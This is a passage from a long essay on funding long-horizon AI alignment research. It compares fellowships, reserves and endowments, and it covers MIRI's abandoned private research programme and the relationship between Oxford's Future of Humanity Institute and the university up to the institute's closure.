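The doctoral schemes mention possible renewals or extensions, but a fellow deciding whether to apply for jobs can't rely on them. A host can do more by offering the fellow a job. Ten scholars left the Research Scholars Programme in autumn 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives plans for eight. Three were taking or continuing jobs at the institute, in its biotechnology group, its AI safety team and the management of the programme. A fourth was becoming an affiliate while studying for a doctorate at Oxford. The other four were moving on to a think tank, a postdoctoral post, a master's degree and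 a new nonprofit with a $200,000 grant.

That is a good record for a first cohort, but an institute can hire half of its departing scholars only while it is growing. Scholars who hope for one of those jobs also have a reason to please the people who make the hiring decisions, and the two-year contract was meant to avoid that.

The Buterin fellowships make the last year harder for some fellows by requiring them to agree to give away half of their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The condition covers companies that are racing to build human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong binding regulation. The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and includes their safety teams. It believes that joining these companies does more harm than good. Fellows who share that view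 lose nothing by accepting the condition. But the companies employ many of the field's researchers, so a fellow who would have considered them has fewer job options and may depend more on the slow academic market.

A phase-down deals with the timing more directly. Suppose a funder pays for three years, decides on renewal at the end of the third, and pays for one more year if it doesn't renew. The fellow can do research until about month 34, when the renewal application is due, and still has a full year afterwards to apply to universities. A four-year award with no phase-down gives about the same amount of time for research, because the fellow has to start looking for a job at month 36.

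The phase-down is cheaper if the funder renews half of its fellows, because each initial award then leads to an average of 3.5 years of support, which costs $658,000 at the MATS rate, compared with $752,000 for four years. The funder would have to tell fellows its decision by the end of the summer, or those it refused would miss the autumn round.

Extra time doesn't give the fellow anything to show an employer. Letting fellows use the outside specialists' reviews as references could help. A hiring committee may not know how to judge three failed definitions of a safe equilibrium, but a reviewer could explain in a letter why they were worth trying and what the failures ruled out.

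### What is known about results

None of these schemes has published an independent evaluation that could show whether its fellows took on longer or riskier work than they otherwise would have. The public evidence comes almost entirely from funders and fellows.

| Scheme | Length | Fellows | Status in late 2026 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Up to 5 years | 40 | Apparently ended after the 2022 class | Announcements of each class |
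| Buterin doctoral fellowship | 5 years | 15 | Closed to new applicants | Names and a list of papers |
| Buterin postdoctoral fellowship | Depends on the appointment | 4 | Closed to new applicants | Names |
| AI2050 | 2 years for the 2024 cohort, 3 years since 2025 | 127 | Active | Achievements chosen by the funder |
| Research Scholars Programme | 2 years | 19 in the first two cohorts | Ended; the institute has closed | Scholars' comments, selected work and eight destinations |
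| Byrnes at Astera | Since August 2022, with no published end date | 1 | Continuing | His own reviews of his work |

The Future of Life Institute will take no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and its *Fellowships* page gives no date for reopening. The institute describes its fellows' impact as deep and lasting. Its evidence for the doctoral awards is a list of 15 papers. Eleven come from the research group of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor in Toronto. The other four date from 2023 and involve four other fellows.

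The list is incomplete. It omits Caspar Oesterheld, a 2023 fellow who co-wrote the Conceptual Reasoning Index in 2026, so a fellow's absence from it is no evidence that they left safety research. The list also doesn't show what the fellowship contributed to each paper. Several of the papers are about breaking language models' safeguards, which is useful work but rarely needs five protected years.

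Scholars in the Research Scholars Programme co-wrote a better-known work, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential paper on how a trained AI system could end up pursuing a goal of its own. However, the programme began in October 2018, so the paper appeared well before any scholar had used the full two years. The institute picked its highlights to illustrate different kinds of success, so they leave out unsuccessful projects.

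The eight known destinations also show little about whether scholars stayed in AI safety. One scholar joined an AI safety team, but the programme also covered biological risks, forecasting and other subjects, so moving into one of those was consistent with its aims. One scholar told Hadshar that the programme had helped far more with personal growth than with career or impact, while another called joining it the best career decision available at the time.

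AI2050 is harder still to judge as support for safety research, because much of the work it funds has other aims. The 2025 senior fellows' projects included an AI chemist and a system for historical reasoning, along with tools for proving that computer code is secure. The 2026 cohort has more projects that are plainly relevant to safety. Kohlhaas reports that Andrea Bajcsy will work on steering robots away from unsafe behaviour. Francis Bach plans an external system for checking whether an AI agent has enough evidence to act, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

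Schmidt Sciences credits its fellows with more than 100 papers and posters in a year, 17 collaborations and a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. One early-career fellow, Jacob Steinhardt, founded the AI research organisation Transluce, according to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Fosters AI Research*. Professors at leading universities publish a lot anyway, and some start organisations, so it isn't possible to tell how much of this the fellowship caused without a comparison group.

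The UK's Future Leaders Fellowships have been studied much more closely. They support early-career researchers in universities and businesses across many fields. In June 2022, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds them, asked RAND Europe to study their impact and value for money. RAND Europe spent several months writing an evaluation framework, then examined how the scheme was working (Motsi-Omoijiade, Francombe and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of the Future Leaders Fellowships scheme*).

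The evaluators interviewed fellows, their host organisations, UKRI managers and rejected applicants. They also analysed UKRI's records, wrote case studies, mapped how the scheme operated and compared it with similar ones. The six evaluation questions included whether the scheme offered something other awards did not, whether it supported a diverse group of people and unusual combinations of disciplines, and what help fellows got after winning.

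The findings were mostly favourable. Applicants, fellows and hosts were satisfied, and people saw the scheme as flexible enough for unconventional research. Motsi-Omoijiade and colleagues identified the length and flexibility of the support as one of the main reasons the scheme worked well. They also found problems that probably wouldn't show up in a list of successful alumni. Some hosts needed to support their fellows better, spending restrictions got in the way, and applying was difficult for people in business without academic links.

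An alignment funder could learn a lot from a smaller version of this evaluation. Rejected applicants could say whether the need for a willing mentor had kept them out, and hosts could explain what happened when a fellow changed direction. But this part of the evaluation was about how well the scheme ran. Fellows who say that long support let them do unconventional work may be right, but receiving several years of funding may bias them in the scheme's favor. An evaluator would also have to follow the applicants who narrowly missed the award to find out whether it changed the fellows' research.

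## Running an institute on reserves or an endowment

A five-year fellowship is only as secure as the organisation that pays for it. An institute with its own money can keep paying its researchers through several bad years without asking a funder for help, until that money runs out.

### How long the money lasts

Suppose an institute spends $6 million a year. If it pays out 4% of its capital each year, it can keep going for ever with

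$6 million ÷ 0.04 = $150 million.

This works only if the investments earn at least 4% a year after inflation. If they earn less, the institute has to cut its budget or slowly use up its capital.

An institute with less capital will eventually run out, though investment returns postpone the date. If it starts with capital C, earns a return r after inflation and spends S at the end of each year, the money lasts

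−ln(1 − rC/S) ÷ ln(1 + r) years.

For $30 million at 4%, the answer is 5.7 years, about eight months longer than if the money had only kept pace with inflation.

| Starting capital | Years with no return after inflation | Years with a 4% return |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 2 | 2.1 |
| $30 million | 5 | 5.7 |
| $60 million | 10 | 13 |
| $90 million | 15 | 23 |
| $120 million | 20 | 41 |
| $150 million | 25 | No limit |

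Increasing the fund from $90 million to $120 million adds about 18 years of operation, and another $30 million makes the institute permanent. But the extra years are all far in the future, when alignment research may be worth much less. At a 4% return, keeping a dollar for another year is worthwhile only if the chance that the work still matters falls by less than about 4% a year. Even Ord's slow forecast implied a fall of about 7% a year.

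A donor who accepts any of those forecasts should therefore usually prefer an institute that spends its capital. Running the same institute for ten years costs about $49 million, which leaves $101 million for other groups. An endowment makes more sense if good researchers are so scarce that faster spending would waste the money, or if the donor expects other funders to lose interest in the field before its problems are solved.

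An institute can protect long-horizon research without being permanent, as long as it has enough money to cover the longest term it has promised. If a theory team uses $2 million of the $6 million annual budget, a reserve of $6 million covers a three-year promise to that team. The board should formally set this money aside. Otherwise the institute's leaders can spend it on something else in a difficult year, and researchers who know this will plan for that possibility.

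How an institute invests should also depend on how much money it has. A 30% fall in the markets would reduce an institute's $30 million to $21 million and its runway from 5.7 years to 3.8. After the same fall, an institute that had $150 million could keep spending $6 million a year for about 31 years while it waited for a recovery. An institute with only a few years of money should probably keep the next two years' spending in cash or something equally safe.

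### What safety organisations have in hand

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI, including conflict between AI systems. It aims to hold 12 months of reserves, and in its annual review it asked donors for $400,000 to expand while keeping to that target (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). Reserves can pay for a long project but can't replace the people who understand it. The center's executive director had stepped down in January, its research director had left in August, and staff departures had led it to cut back its community work.

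When Forethought published *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it had enough money to last until mid-December 2026. It wanted $2.4 million to continue at its basic budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well. It was hiring researchers at the time, so anyone who joined early in 2026 would have had an employer with less than a year of money in hand.

MIRI aims for at least two years of reserves. MIRI (2025) explained that this lets it hire with more confidence and start projects with long time horizons. At the end of 2025 it was well short of that target, with $10 million in reserves and a budget of about $8 million for the next year.

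| Organisation | Date | Runway | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Late 2025 | 12 months | Its target for reserves |
| Forethought | Late 2025 | About a year | Money until mid-December 2026 at its basic budget |
| MIRI | End of 2022 | 3 to 4 years | $23.6 million in cash and investments, at its spending rates for 2019–2023 |
| MIRI | End of 2024 | Just over 2 years | $16 million in reserves |
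| MIRI | End of 2025, before new donations | 15 months | $10 million in reserves |
| MIRI | Early 2026 | Over 3 years | About $26 million after new donations |

The 2022 figure comes from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024). Only the 2022 and 2026 figures would cover the three years needed for the debate theorem, and by then MIRI had given up its largest research programme.

### MIRI's unpublished programme

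From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations. In 2017 it added new research directions, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and its executive director, Nate Soares. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a system until it performs well, without anyone needing to understand how it works. MIRI wanted instead a foundation that people could understand and direct from the start.

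In *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that MIRI's researchers were building software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions. Their goal was "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The older theory had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. MIRI planned to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon".

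In the same post, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares worried that a better understanding of optimisation could help other people build more powerful AI. He also thought half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. Researchers had reported that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to share.

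Soares expected the policy to make recruits harder to attract and assess, reduce useful criticism from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and leave donors less able to tell whether the work deserved support.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of MIRI, already found the technical quality of MIRI's research difficult to judge, which was partly why it gave only $500,000 in 2016. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), one of the main reasons was an outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's published work on logical induction. This is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved. Under the 2018 policy, a similar result from the new programme would probably have stayed inside MIRI.

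In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy. With the rest of an earlier grant, this would cover about 60% of the budgets MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021. An Open Philanthropy committee set the size of the main contribution by combining its members' judgements, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020).

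In a December 2020 statement published in MIRI's review of the year (MIRI, 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution by MIRI, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The project had also moved too slowly for the time he thought was left before advanced AI. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments.

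### What the money paid for afterwards

MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it already had strong support for the year and wanted to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors. Five months later, it announced two large donations in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, the largest donation in its history, and Buterin gave about $4.4 million.

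The investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. These limits kept MIRI from spending the whole gift on a rapid expansion, but MIRI already had all the money, so it didn't have to apply for each instalment. At the end of 2024, donors' restrictions still applied to $6.3 million of MIRI's $15.2 million in net assets, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025).

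MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. It supported agent foundations and the 2017 research on a smaller scale, and wrote up its general views on AI risk. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and were surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers were taking the danger. Lisa Thiergart dissented in a note to MIRI's announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

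Between 2019 and 2023, MIRI's annual spending ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, according to MIRI (2024). Most of its reserves were in American and foreign shares and bonds, and a good year in the markets helped MIRI stay above its two-year target in 2024. It still relied on past donations that year, taking in $1.5 million and spending $6.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

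In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI estimated in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that the fundraiser and these two gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. Adding them to the $10 million it expected to have at the end of 2025 gives about $26 million, slightly less than triple.

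These donors were supporting a different kind of organisation from the one Open Philanthropy had funded in 2017. Reserves let MIRI survive the failure of its main programme but didn't keep it doing long-term research. A donor who wants the research to continue has to restrict the gift to that purpose, which would also make it harder for the institute to stop when the research isn't working.

### Why the programme ended

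MIRI may have been frank because it did not urgently need donations. In December 2019, while asking donors for money, it described the programme as making "steady progress" but admitted that the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, when it was not running a fundraiser, it called the programme a failure. Its leaders had another year of evidence by then, so the money may have made no difference. But if MIRI had needed donors to fund its 2021 budget that month, it would have had a strong reason to describe the work as slow but promising.

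MIRI made the decision before the large donations of 2021, so they can't explain it. In December 2020 it was relying heavily on a two-year general support grant from Open Philanthropy. A project grant might have ended with the project, so the staff could have lost their jobs by admitting failure. The case therefore supports multi-year general grants at least as much as it supports reserves.

MIRI's leaders may also be unusually willing to announce bad news. They have since said publicly that the field, including their own work, has moved far too slowly. Other institutes with enough money for two years might well keep a failing programme going, since nobody outside could force them to stop.

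Secrecy is another possible cause. In Manso's model, explorers need to know when a method has failed, and the MIRI researchers could learn this only from one another. An outside specialist might have noticed a flaw in the theory after one year instead of three. MIRI had predicted that it would lose this kind of criticism, but outsiders can't tell whether the criticism would have helped, because the work is still mostly private.

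MIRI's public work from the same years offers a rough comparison. Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which describes how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also had authors from MIRI. Other researchers could criticise and build on all of this.

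This doesn't show that openness made the public work better, because that work dealt with different problems and MIRI warned that it was unrepresentative of the research as a whole. None of it showed how to align an advanced AI system either. But it clearly left something for other people to use, even if its authors later moved on. The private programme cost about $9 million if it took half of a $6 million annual budget for three years, and outsiders can't even learn from it which approaches to avoid.

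MIRI could have reduced that risk without publishing anything dangerous by having two outside specialists review its work each year under a confidentiality agreement. Reviewing a large programme would take more time than reviewing a single grant, but even ten times the cost assumed earlier would be only 2% of a $6 million budget. The reviewers could also have helped Soares distinguish a flawed theory from poor execution.

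The problem may also have been too hard for anyone to solve in three years. Replacing gradient descent with something equally general would be an enormous achievement, and MIRI's leaders saw no promise in most of the alternatives other groups were pursuing. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory and the money to continue, but they chose to stop, largely because they thought advanced AI was coming soon. MIRI's reserves had removed the grant deadline, but its leaders were still working to a deadline based on their own forecast.

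The most plausible of these explanations is that funding affected MIRI's decision to stop, though this explains why MIRI could admit failure, not why the research failed. The evidence can't show whether the research failed because of secrecy or because the problem was hard. Either way, one failed programme would be weak evidence against reserves, since funders who support long shots should expect most of them to fail.

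### Endowments

Permanent endowments are fairly common outside AI safety. The Carnegie United Kingdom Trust began in 1913 with $10 million from Andrew Carnegie and is still operating, according to Carnegie UK's *Report of the Trustees for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026). The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity, has a separate endowment trust that held £144.6 million at the end of 2025, according to Civil Society's *Income at tech education charity falls by 128m following restructure* (2026). A 4% payout would be £5.8 million a year, although the foundation can also spend the capital.

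No alignment institute seems to fund itself from the returns on its own capital, though a private arrangement might not appear in public accounts. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another, comes closest in name. When it began in 2021, it announced a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's website calls this money a "philanthropic endowment".

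The Cooperative AI Foundation's founding gift was a promise to pay for several years of work, and the foundation has been spending it. It received $3.0 million in 2024 as one instalment of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025). That commitment may be the rest of the original pledge. The foundation kept its reserves in cash and made no investments. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists zero endowment income for each year from 2022 to 2024.

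At the end of 2024, the institute had reserves of £2.7 million, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. Its policy requires only enough to cover three months of general operating costs, or about £150,000. At 4% interest, the £4.0 million it had in the bank would have earned about that much in a year.

A pledge of this kind can still support long work. According to its list of grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Vincent Conitzer $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, a longer term than most of the alignment grants described earlier. When Tilli (2025) described the foundation's results through 2024 in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, many of its research projects were unfinished, and it was too early to judge their long-term effects.

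In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a gift that might have endowed several institutes. It was a large share of the cryptocurrency tokens that people had sent him that year, which were worth more than $1 billion at their peak, according to MEXC's *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026). Selling so many tokens would have brought in much less than their peak price. The institute's own net assets were only $4.3 million at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026), although related organisations may hold more.

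Disagreements like this are one reason for donors to avoid endowments, because an endowed institute can change its aims without losing its income. MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about AI smarter than humans as quickly as possible. It turned to alignment around 2003 and now campaigns for a halt. Most people who worry about AI would call that an improvement, but a donor who had endowed the original mission would have ended up funding work against it.

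Cost is another reason. The $150 million needed to endow one institute is about what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave to the whole field in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in total that year, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, so it would need about five years of giving at that rate to endow one institute.

Donors also lose the power to reward good work. The studies of tenure suggest that job security alone leads researchers to try new things without necessarily producing more important results. At an endowed institute, only the board can require a later review of whether the work succeeded, and its members may be too close to the staff to judge it strictly.

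Investing money in AI companies could make waiting to spend it more attractive. Macroscopic Ventures invested early in Anthropic. Shares in such companies would probably gain most if AI advanced quickly, which is when safety groups might need money most urgently. But an institute that held these shares itself would profit from the companies whose systems it studies, and it could lose much of its income if AI progress stalled.

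A donor can give researchers most of the security of an endowment by copying the schedule of MIRI's 2021 gift. Funding the institute for five years at $6 million a year would cost about $27 million if the money earned a 4% return. The donor would give the whole sum at the start, limit how much the institute could spend each year, and decide in the fourth year whether to add more.

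## Placing an institute inside a university

A university usually employs the staff of an institute inside it and holds the institute's grants, so it also decides whether the institute may hire. An institute can therefore have years of funding and be unable to spend it. In 2018 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the home of the Research Scholars Programme, won the largest donation its faculty had ever received. Much of that money was still unspent when FHI closed in 2024.

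### What a host provides and controls

A university can sponsor visas for a new institute's staff, supply it with students and lend it a name that outsiders respect. FHI also found its first donor through Oxford. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Nick Bostrom already belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he heard that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future at the university. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part paid for FHI.

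In return, Oxford controlled appointments. New staff had to fit its pay scales, and faculty from outside FHI sat on the panels that chose them. It was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from fields other than philosophy, according to the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers.

These rules apply even to outside money, because the university has to accept a grant before the institute can use it. Early in the pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The expansion never happened.

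A host can also shrink an institute without cutting its funding, by forbidding new hiring. Suppose an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts, a third of which end each year, and it extends about 30% of them, which is Sandberg's rough estimate for FHI. Under a hiring ban, the staff falls to about 31 after one year, 21 after two and 12 after three. The institute could slow the decline by extending more contracts, but only if the host agrees.

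### What FHI did with its protection

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding. It aimed to shield a small group of researchers from ordinary academic pressures while they studied large questions about humanity's future.

At first, being inside a university gave FHI little protection. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. They took European Union money for work on the ethics of human enhancement, and later worked on insurance risk for the reinsurer Amlin. They tried to deliver what these grants required while keeping some time for the questions they cared about. They knew that some of this work was done to satisfy funders and other academics rather than to answer those questions.

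| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, which James Martin funded | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | About £0.8 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

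The 2018 grant alone was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given FHI in its first decade. FHI also received a €2 million grant from the European Research Council. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

Researchers at FHI had no teaching duties, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. FHI held very few planning meetings, and most meetings were for discussing ideas, often informally around a whiteboard. This freedom allowed Bostrom to change his plans for a book. In 2009 he began one about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became his best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone on one-year grants would have had to explain that change to funders several times.

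The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its closing statement says it helped start the study of existential risk, AI alignment and AI governance, among other subjects. That seems fair, although former staff wrote the statement and nobody can know what the same people would have done elsewhere. Sandberg acknowledges that outside associates did most of the work to build many of these fields.

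FHI protected its junior researchers only briefly, because their contracts ran for two or three years and most weren't extended. Sandberg defends the short contracts, arguing that Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so they let FHI take a chance on unusual people. But as with other two-year awards, anyone who wanted a university post afterwards had to start looking about halfway through. FHI's protection most benefited those who stayed, such as Bostrom and Sandberg. Sandberg arrived in January 2006 and was still there near the institute's end.

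### The dispute with the faculty

FHI's staff invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into FHI's account had taken that many emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes each, 308 emails take more than 15 hours.

The faculty had complaints too. Ough, a journalist who interviewed many former staff, reports that FHI's people used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept getting the monthly bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" during his time there.

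FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. The faculty had too few administrators to process all the hiring that the 2018 grant was supposed to pay for.

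In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, though FHI negotiated occasional exceptions. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which former staff say was poorly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Sandberg also concludes that FHI put too little effort into that relationship.

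FHI's leaders considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university, but many of the staff valued the connection with Oxford. The AI governance programme that FHI started in 2017 became its largest team, then left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sandberg considers a great success.

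In January 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and his recent apology for it. According to Ough's sources, the university wouldn't discuss FHI's future with the remaining staff during the suspension, because that was a matter for the director. The university ended its investigation in August, concluding that Bostrom did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

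Late that year, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university cited a lack of administrative capacity and denied that the email played any part. In its public statement, which the Oxford Times printed, the university said only that it had considered the best structures for its research. The head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough, so most of what is known about the faculty's motives comes from people who worked at FHI.

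Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020. Still, FHI began with a three-year grant and lasted 19 years. Oxford was probably most useful to it at the start, when few other places would have taken the subject seriously. By 2020 FHI had a reputation and a large donor of its own, so it needed Oxford less, but Oxford had as much control over it as before.

### Advice and proposals for a successor

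Sandberg advises anyone founding a similar institute to begin with the important questions and find exceptional people to work on them. He thinks long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a larger sum that is short-term and restricted. He also advises founders to tolerate eccentrics, care little about credentials and hire administrators who are curious about the research. In his view, the institute also needs people who can explain it to its host university, and more structure as it grows. Sandberg admits that FHI partly failed to provide that structure.

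One member of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) doubted that anyone could recreate the institute by copying its organisation, because so much depended on a few rare people and their intellectual culture. If that's right, an agreement with a host university can only protect a group that is already good.

Days after the closure, Oliver Habryka published *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”* (2024), asking who would join or fund a successor. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the LessWrong forum and has a campus in Berkeley, California. The new institute would belong to Lightcone and so avoid university rules. Habryka expected he could raise the money but was less sure that enough excellent researchers would come.

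One commenter who had spent time at FHI recommended that Lightcone first recruit one or more research leaders who could attract good people and turn away those who would dilute the group. Lightcone could then invite researchers for a week or two, and later for one to three months, before deciding whether to open a permanent institute. The commenter also pointed out that FHI had been one of the few places where people could discuss these subjects seriously, while a new institute would have to compete with many others. It would also lack the respectability that Oxford had given FHI.

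The institute doesn't seem to have opened. In November 2024 Lightcone asked for about $3 million to fund its existing work for the next 12 months, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). A year later, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1.46 million raised towards a goal of $2 million, mainly for its website and related projects. Researchers at an institute inside Lightcone would not have been bound by a faculty's hiring rules, but their employer would have had to appeal to donors every year.

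### Hosts in Cambridge and Oxford

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities and risks of AI, opened at Cambridge in October 2016. According to Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, its core funding was £10 million over ten years. A centre with a ten-year grant can promise a three-year term to anyone it hires in the first seven years. FHI's original funding lasted three years, so it could cover a term of that length only for someone who started on the first day.

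But £1 million a year is not much for ten projects at several universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named Bostrom as the lead in Oxford and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London. Stuart Russell, who also founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group at Berkeley, was to lead the work at that university. The University of Cambridge's donor page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, still lists Imperial and Berkeley as partners but no longer mentions Oxford. A centre with several hosts can continue after losing one of them.

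If the ten-year grant began at the launch, it ended in October 2026. Cambridge still invites donations to the centre, but it isn't clear what has replaced the core funding. Anyone hired near the end of such a grant faces the same uncertainty as someone on a short grant, unless the funder decides whether to renew it several years before it ends.

The Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, is a closer comparison to FHI because it belonged to the same Oxford faculty. After it opened in 2018, its researchers published many papers in respected philosophy and economics journals. Some of its work was long-horizon AI safety theory, including work on how to design AI agents that don't resist being shut down. Ough describes the institute as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand, and says it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

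The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. Its closing page gives no reason, so the closure can't be counted as another failure by the host. A lack of money doesn't clearly explain it either. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £2.07 million for operating costs, and later grants added £2.4 million. The institute lasted only seven years, despite good academic work and a place at a famous university.

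### Before signing with a host

A founder has the most bargaining power before the first large gift arrives. The clause on hiring matters most. A university won't give up all control over people it legally employs, but it might agree that an institute with enough money can hire staff and renew their contracts as it chooses. It might also agree that any hiring freeze aimed at the institute alone will end after six months unless a senior official outside the department extends it and gives written reasons.

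The founder should keep most of the money outside the university. A separate charity could hold it and pay the university a year's costs at a time, so the institute could still use the rest if it moved. The Global Priorities Institute received some of its grants through a charity, Effective Ventures. Holding money in a separate charity would have made it much easier for FHI to leave its university, though it wouldn't have lifted the hiring freeze. Running a charity costs money, however, and a university may be less helpful to an institute that can easily leave.

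The agreement should also cover what happens when it ends. FHI's staff had roughly half a year between the decision not to renew their contracts and the closure. Twelve months' notice would give staff time for one round of university job applications. The institute should keep its name, data and website, since FHI lost the ability to update its site in 2022.

The founder can ask other institutes at the university how long their last three appointments took, from the advertisement to the first day of work. Putting a small grant through the university's system before a large one would show how many emails the process takes. The founder should also find out how the department judges research. If it counts journal papers, the agreement should state that reviews of the institute will consider other results, including useful failures.

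Good administration costs little compared with a freeze. At an assumed £60,000 a year each, two extra administrators in the faculty would have cost £600,000 over five years, less than 5% of the 2018 grant. They could have met FHI's managers every month to deal with problems before either side lost patience. The agreement should also name a deputy with authority to speak to the university if the director is absent or suspended.

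Finally, the founder should set a date or a size at which both sides will reconsider the arrangement, such as when the institute has half as many staff as its host department. FHI's governance team got four years of support from Oxford and left while it was still growing. An institute that needs to build something quickly may do better to start outside a university. ARIA bars universities from directly hosting the focused research organisations it funds.

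## Setting up a focused research organisation

A focused research organisation (FRO) is set up with a plan to close. Its staff work full time on one technical obstacle that is holding back a field, and they have to build something other people will use before the funding runs out.

### Convergent's model

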